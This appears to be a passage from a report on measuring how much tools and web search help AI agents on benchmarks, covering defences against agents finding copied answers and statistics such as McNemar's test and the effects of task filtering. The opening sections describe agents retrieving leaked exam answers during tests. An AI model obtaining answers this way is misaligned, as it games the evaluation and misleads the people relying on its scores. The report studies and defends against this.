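Blocking whole sites can also remove legitimate help. Hugging Face hosts a lot of scientific data unrelated to the exam, and web archives hold old pages that may exist nowhere else. Some of the 15-point drop in Han and colleagues' experiment could therefore come from losing useful material. Their experiment is still the most direct evidence that blocking works, but it covers only one site and three agents. To measure the effect of a longer list, a developer would have to run the same model with and without the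 list and publish both scores.

### Checking what the agent read

Anthropic also checks the logs for copies that the blocklist missed. Claude Opus 5 read every transcript from Fable 5.1's run with tools and flagged those in which Fable 5.1 seemed to have retrieved an answer from a source about the exam. Anthropic then marked the confirmed cases as wrong. According to the web page *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic used the same procedure for Mythos Preview, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer.

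This review can catch a copy on a site that nobody has listed, but only if the reviewer recognises it. A program can search the retrieved pages for the exact wording of a question, as Han and colleagues recommend. It would miss a paraphrase, a translation or a screenshot, though an AI reviewer might notice one. The reviewer also has to judge whether a page copied the question or was its original source.

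Marking every confirmed case as wrong can lower a score by more than the copies raised it. Suppose an agent finds answers to 3% of the questions and would have solved 64% of those without the copies. If the copies raise its accuracy on them by 15 points, they add 0.45 points to its total. Marking them all wrong removes those 0.45 points and another 1.9 points (0.03 × 64) that the agent would have earned anyway. Rerunning those questions with the page that contains the answers blocked would be more accurate. However, the stricter rule prevents a developer from benefiting by leaving copies within reach.

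Han and colleagues recommend using several of these defences together because each misses some cases. They also ask developers to describe their filters and publish the scores after filtering. For agents that anyone can download, they also recommend publishing complete logs so that outsiders can look for copies. They released the logs of their own experiments, although they acknowledge that doing so can spread the questions further.

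### Keeping the answers off the web

Restricting who can download a test offers limited protection. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA require users to request access on Hugging Face, but people with access uploaded unrestricted copies. Some also removed the canary string, a distinctive piece of text that designers include so AI developers can recognise a test and leave it out of their training data. Han and colleagues asked for several copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed or restricted, but more can appear.

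A date filter can in principle exclude every copy of the test, because a copy can't be older than the test, but it also excludes more research as the test ages. The exam's paper first appeared in January 2025, so an agent limited to earlier pages in late 2026 would miss nearly two years of research. AstaBench's fixed collection of papers makes dates easier to control, but it doesn't test how well an agent searches the open web.

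When a benchmark's questions are replaced often, copies of them have less time to spread. ArXivMath, for example, takes new problems each month from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. On the 49 problems from June 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them, averaged over four runs. The difference is 5 correct answers out of 196 attempts, so a set this small can't measure a modest gain precisely. Anthropic warns that the model's training data may include some of the June abstracts.

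The answer to a new problem may already be online. ArXivMath problems, for example, come from public abstracts, so an agent with web search might find the result there. This wouldn't count as search-time contamination, because the abstract came before the problem, but the agent would still have looked up the answer to a problem meant to test its mathematics. Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents mainly on information-finding tasks, where locating the right page is part of the skill being tested.

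Designers can also keep most of the questions private. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) released only about 20% of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which are easy for people but which AI models sometimes get wrong. Outsiders can then check only a sample for mistakes. The designers also have to trust any company whose model they test, because the questions pass through its computers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a record of the private questions.

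Web search makes it even harder to keep test questions private. An agent that types part of a private question into a search engine sends that text to another company, and sharing a log of the run would make it public. Testers can keep questions away from outside search services by running a search tool on their own computers, but the agent can then search only the pages they have stored.

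## How should the size of a reported gain be read?

The size of an agent's tool gain depends on luck, on which runs the testers counted, on how they expressed the gain and on which tasks they kept, even if the agent found no copied answers and its two runs were well matched. GPT-5's result on SciAgentBench, which has 259 tasks, illustrates all four. Its success rate was 32.3% without tools and 41.3% with them, a gain of 9.0 points.

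### The margin around nine points

Another run, or another 259 tasks of the same kind, would have given a somewhat different gain. Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas. For two separate samples of N tasks, with success rates p₀ and p₁,

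standard error = √[ p₀(1 − p₀)/N + p₁(1 − p₁)/N ].

The standard error of GPT-5's gain is √[(0.323 × 0.677 + 0.413 × 0.587) / 259] ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain, from +0.7 to +17.3 points.

That interval is probably too wide, because GPT-5 attempted the same tasks both times, and a task that is hard without tools tends to be hard with them too. A paired calculation takes this into account. If g is the gain and d is the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree,

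standard error = √[ (d − g²) / N ].

The two success rates don't determine d. If we assume that the runs disagree on 25% of the tasks, the standard error is √[(0.25 − 0.0081) / 259] ≈ 0.031, and the interval narrows to between +3 and +15 points. In numbers of tasks, the assumption looks like this:

| | Solved without tools | Failed without tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with tools | 63 | 44 | 107 |
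| Failed with tools | 21 | 131 | 152 |
| Total | 84 | 175 | 259 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 44 and the 21. The other 194 tasks had the same outcome in both runs, so they can't show which condition is better. If tools made no difference, each changed task would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The test compares the imbalance with what coin tosses would produce:

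z = (44 − 21) / √(44 + 21) ≈ 2.9.

Chance would produce an imbalance this large in either direction only about 0.4% of the time.

When few tasks change outcome, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities directly. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios and found the traditional exact version too cautious. It recommends a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact result. For DeepSeek V4 Flash's 9-to-3 split on SWE-bench Science, the mid-p version lowers the probability from 15% to 9%, which still isn't strong evidence that guidance helped.

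### How much could the two runs disagree?

The assumed 25% affects the width of the interval but not the conclusion that GPT-5 gained something.

| Share of tasks that changed | Solved only with tools | Solved only without | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (the minimum possible) | 23 | 0 | +5.5 to +12.5 |
| 15% | 31 | 8 | +4.4 to +13.6 |
| 25% | 44 | 21 | +3.0 to +15.0 |
| 47% (two unrelated runs) | 72 | 49 | +0.7 to +17.3 |

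A rule of thumb supports a figure near 25%. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to √[p(1 − p)/N], where p is one model's score. For a score of 41.3% on 259 tasks, the rule gives a margin of 6.0 points, the same margin that our assumption gives. But the rule comes from comparisons between different models, not between one model's runs with and without tools. On SEE, the set of questions about experimental images, six models changed between right and wrong on only 9% to 16% of the questions when given tools.

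Wang's rule is also a reason for caution when ranking models by their gains. The gains of the 19 models on SciAgentBench have a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Under the rule, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.8 points even if every model had the same true gain. GPT-5's gain of 9.0 points is therefore indistinguishable from Grok 4.1's 9.9, and the largest gain in the table, Claude Sonnet 4's 13.5 points, is probably partly due to chance.

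### Fifty-four tasks are not many

Breaking a score down by difficulty level makes the margins wider, because each level has fewer tasks. GPT-5's 58.8% at level 1 comes from at most 54 tasks, so its margin is

1.96 × √(0.588 × 0.412 / 54) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 points in each direction. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. The margin for a tool gain at level 1 would be about as wide if the runs disagreed on 25% of the tasks, so a 9-point gain there could easily be chance.

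For scores near 0% or 100%, the usual formula breaks down. Pixtral solved none of the 32 life sciences tasks without tools, and the formula gives 0% ± 0, as if no uncertainty remained. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the formula on simulated results where they knew the true score. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, among others:

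[ p + z²/2N ± z√( p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N² ) ] / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96.

This gives a range from 0% to 10.7% for Pixtral but changes little for GPT-5's level 1 score, which is near the middle of the scale.

### Counting the missing runs

The calculations so far assume that all 259 tasks count towards both success rates, but the published percentages don't fit that assumption. With 54 tasks at level 1, solving 31 would give 57.4% and solving 32 would give 59.3%, so no whole number of solved tasks gives 58.8%. The other two levels have the same problem.

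| Level | Stated number of tasks | GPT-5's score | Nearest possible score | Count that fits exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 58.8% | 59.3% (32 tasks) | 30 of 51 |
| 2 | 126 | 38.4% | 38.1% (48 tasks) | 48 of 125 |
| 3 | 79 | 34.6% | 34.2% (27 tasks) | 27 of 78 |

The counts that fit add up to 105 of 254, or 41.3%, which is GPT-5's published overall score. Its scores by subject give the same total. Without tools, its scores by subject suggest a total of 83 of 257.

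Five runs with tools and two without probably ended with no response, and Shen and colleagues leave such runs out of their success rates. These counts are inferred from rounded percentages, but two separate breakdowns of the with-tools score support them. If these runs count as failures, GPT-5 scored 40.5% with tools and 32.0% without, and its gain falls from 9.0 points to 8.5.

The correction is small for GPT-5, but it reverses Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct's published gain of 0.9 points. That model's percentages fit 51 tasks solved out of 213 with tools and 59 out of 257 without, so 46 of the 259 runs with tools seem to be missing. Counting them as failures turns the gain into a loss of about 3 points. Claude Sonnet 4's scores fit all 259 tasks in both conditions, so its 13.5-point gain doesn't change.

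Counting every missing run as a failure may be too harsh. Shen and colleagues limited each request to 300 seconds, and a slow server could push a request past that limit even if the model was working correctly. Benchmark reports could include one score that counts missing runs as failures and one that excludes them, along with the number of missing runs in each condition.

### Running the same agent again

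*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much results vary between identical runs. It tested three models in two harnesses on 500 coding tasks, with ten runs of each set-up and 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always output the most likely next word, didn't remove the variation. Two runs typically diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small early differences grew into different strategies.

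One agent in the study, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Many results in a table that marks each task as solved or failed could therefore change if the agent were run again.

Results on some tasks would therefore differ between runs with and without tools even if the tools did nothing. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems, ran one agent three times on 107 tasks. The agent solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 every time. On average, two of its runs would disagree on about 21% of the tasks. If GPT-5 is similarly variable, most of the assumed 25% disagreement between its runs with and without tools would be ordinary run-to-run variation.

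Averaging repeated runs reduces that part of the uncertainty. With K runs in each condition,

standard error = √[ (T + R/K) / N ],

where R is the variation between runs and T is the variation in how much tools help on different tasks. With R = 0.21 and a total of 0.24, T is about 0.04. Five runs in each condition would then reduce the margin from 6.0 points to about 3.4. This is only an illustration, since R comes from another agent and another benchmark. But it fits a general result of Wang's, that variation between runs usually outweighs variation between tasks in paired comparisons.

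More runs cannot bring the margin in this example below about 2.3 points, because the choice of tasks still adds uncertainty. Whether the margin should include that uncertainty depends on the question being asked. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes between accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population needs a wider margin, and two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on that population. A laboratory choosing an agent for its own work usually needs the accuracy on the wider population.

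### Questions that belong together

SciAgentBench correctly counts whole tasks instead of treating its 1,134 sub-questions as separate tests. Sub-questions from the same task share a molecule, a figure or an earlier result, so an agent that gets one wrong is more likely to get the others wrong. Treating them as independent would shrink the margin of error on a score of 41.3% from 6.0 points to 2.9. Five runs of 259 tasks also shouldn't be counted as 1,295 separate tasks.

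A standard correction, the design effect, shows how much information a group of related questions contains. For groups of m questions,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ (rho) is 0 if the results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions. With an average of 4.4 sub-questions per task and ρ = 0.5, the 1,134 sub-questions would be worth about 420.

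The loss can be much larger when a benchmark produces many variants from one template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this loss on school arithmetic. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Coding tasks from the same software project had much less in common than arithmetic problems from the same template, with a typical ρ of 0.034 compared with 0.74.

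LABBench2's 400 sequence questions come from 20 templates with 20 variants each. If the variants are as alike as the arithmetic ones, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.74 ≈ 15, and the 400 questions carry as much information as about 27 independent ones. If they are as varied as the coding tasks, that number is about 240. The true number could fall between these two or outside them, so it would be unwise to calculate a margin of error as if all 400 questions were independent.

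How to read a gain from tools depends on whether the changed answers come from groups of similar questions. If a database tool corrects the answers to ten variants of the same question, those ten corrections show only that the tool works for one kind of question. Miller gives a version of the paired formula that accounts for such groups.

### Points, percentages and headroom

GPT-5's gain from tools can be described in at least three ways. The point gain was 9.0. The relative gain was 28% (9.0 / 32.3), meaning that GPT-5 solved 28% more tasks with tools than without them. The gain was also 13% (9.0 / 67.7) of its headroom, the distance between its score without tools and 100%.

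Models can rank differently on the three measures. The next table adds Mythos Preview's result on Humanity's Last Exam and two other models from SciAgentBench. SciAgent-4B is the smaller of the two models that Shen and colleagues trained.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Point gain | Relative gain | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 35.9% | 13.5 | 60% | 17% |
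| GPT-5 | 32.3% | 41.3% | 9.0 | 28% | 13% |
| Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 14% | 18% |
| SciAgent-4B | 17.4% | 25.2% | 7.8 | 45% | 9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 has the largest point gain and relative gain, but Mythos Preview closed slightly more of its headroom. SciAgent-4B comes second by relative gain and last by the other two measures. A model's rank therefore depends partly on the measure used.

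Relative gain makes improvements look larger for models that start with low scores. An improvement from 1% to 3% is a relative gain of 200%, yet the model still fails almost everything. Share of headroom, which is the gain divided by the distance from the starting score to a perfect score, favours models that start high. It is also calculated from a perfect score that models can't reach if some reference answers are wrong.

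The share of headroom counts the failures that tools fixed minus the successes they spoiled, so it can be smaller than the share of failures fixed. In the assumed table for GPT-5, tools fixed 44 of 175 failures (25%) and spoiled 21 of 84 successes (also 25%). The net gain of 23 tasks is only 13% of the 175 failures. A developer who could prevent the spoiled answers would nearly double the gain without improving the tools.

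### What an extra solution costs

A gain may not be worth its cost. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) divides the cost of an attempt by its probability of success, which gives the expected cost of one correct solution if attempts are independent. By this measure, tools make GPT-5's correct solutions less expensive only if an attempt with tools costs less than 1.28 times as much as one without (41.3 / 32.3). This break-even ratio is always one plus the relative gain, so relative gain is the most useful of the three measures for judging whether tools are worth their cost.

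If an attempt costs $0.10 without tools and $0.20 with them, for example, a correct solution costs $0.31 without tools and $0.48 with them. Tools therefore raise the average cost of a correct solution, but that average doesn't show which tasks the model would never solve without them, however often it tried. Erol and colleagues calculate the cost of a correct solution separately for each problem and treat it as infinite if the model never succeeds. They also compare this cost with that of paying a human expert.

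For a scientist who wants as many tasks solved as possible, the cost of each additional solution is more relevant. In the example, using tools on 100 tasks costs an extra $10 and solves nine more tasks, which is $1.11 per additional solution. That is cheap if the alternative is an hour of a chemist's time. But someone also has to check which of the 100 answers are correct, and that could cost far more than the tools.

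### How choosing tasks enlarges a gain

All these measures depend on which tasks the designers keep. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 tasks, a model solves 600 both with and without tools, 100 only with tools, and 300 in neither condition.

| Tasks kept | Solved without tools | Solved with tools | Point gain | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 700 (70%) | 10 | 25% |
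| 400, after dropping the 600 solved without tools | 0 | 100 (25%) | 25 | 25% |
| 200, after also dropping 200 that the model can't solve | 0 | 100 (50%) | 50 | 50% |

The gain rises from 10 points to 50, although the model, the tools and the 100 tasks it solves only with tools stay the same. The share of headroom doesn't change when the designers drop tasks the model solves without tools, but it doubles when they drop tasks it can't solve even with tools.

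Filtering out the tasks that a model gets right alone can also hide the harm that tools do. Suppose that the model gets 600 tasks right alone but misses 30 of them when it uses tools. The true gain over the whole pool is then 7 points, but dropping the 600 tasks removes all 30 of those errors, and the gain on the remaining tasks is still 25 points. ChemToolAgent's results suggest that this matters in practice, because tools lowered its scores mostly on general questions that the models often got right alone.

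Readers need to know whether the filtering models had tools, because that affects whether filtering raises or lowers the reported gain. If the designers dropped the 700 tasks that the model can solve with tools, none of the 100 rescued tasks would remain, and the gain would be zero.

### SciAgentBench's filters

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 screened SciAgentBench's roughly 5,000 candidate tasks. Shen and colleagues describe the prompts as zero-shot, meaning without worked examples, and mention no tools. The screening also came before the tasks entered the tool environment, so the models almost certainly worked without tools. Filtering tasks this way enlarges the reported gain from tools.

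The next step enlarges the gain further. Shen and colleagues ran the remaining tasks in the environment and kept only those with a complete, working sequence of tool calls. This removes tasks that the available tools can't solve, much like dropping some of the 300 in the invented pool. The two aren't quite the same, because a model may still fail to find a working sequence that exists.

The tools also fit the tasks unusually well, because the designers built them from common calculations in five existing sets of science questions and then took the benchmark's tasks from the same sets. A chemist with a new problem could not be sure that somebody had already built the right function.

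GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were used to filter the tasks and were also tested on the benchmark. The filter removed tasks that they tended to get right, so it probably lowered their scores without tools more than those of models not used for filtering. This could make their gains look larger than other models' gains, although GPT-5 still had the highest score without tools.

A worse problem would arise if a benchmark reused the filtering run as its without-tools score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, and the designers keep the 100 it fails. Its reused score on those tasks would be zero, but on a second attempt it would solve about 50 by luck, so even a useless tool would appear to add about 50 points. In a fresh run without tools, the model would also solve about 50, and the false gain would disappear. SciAgentBench seems to avoid this error, since it has a separate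 without-tools prompt and 17 of its 19 models weren't used for filtering.

The final 259 tasks don't provide enough information to calculate how much the filters enlarged GPT-5's gain. If tools made no difference on any of the discarded candidates, its 22 extra solutions would amount to a gain of only 0.4 points over the original 5,000 candidates. That assumption is extreme, so the true figure is probably higher. The 9.0-point gain is best read as applying to difficult tasks that suitable tools can solve, not to scientific questions in general.

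### Why designers filter anyway

Filtering delays saturation and saves the cost of running tasks that every model solves. Older tests such as MMLU are already saturated, and *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that leading models score above 90% on MMLU. Checking that each task has a working solution removes broken tasks, which would otherwise count as agent failures.

Filtering doesn't weaken the evidence that tools help. In the invented pool, 100 tasks change from failed to solved and none change back, whichever tasks the designers drop. McNemar's test therefore gives z = 100 / √100 = 10 in all three rows of the table. A filtered benchmark can provide the same evidence for an effect at a fifth of the cost, but it no longer measures the size of the effect in the original pool.

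Designers can recover that size if they record how many tasks each filter removed and test a random sample of the discarded ones in both conditions. The gain for the whole pool is then the average of the gains in the kept and discarded groups, weighted by the number of tasks in each. In the invented pool, where the 400 kept tasks have a gain of 25 points and the 600 discarded ones have none,

0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 0 = 10 points.

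If tools turn 30 of the 600 discarded tasks from successes into failures, the score on that group falls by 5 points, and the weighted average gain is 7 points. A sample of 100 or 200 discarded tasks would give only a rough estimate of that drop, but it could show whether the filter excluded a substantial loss.
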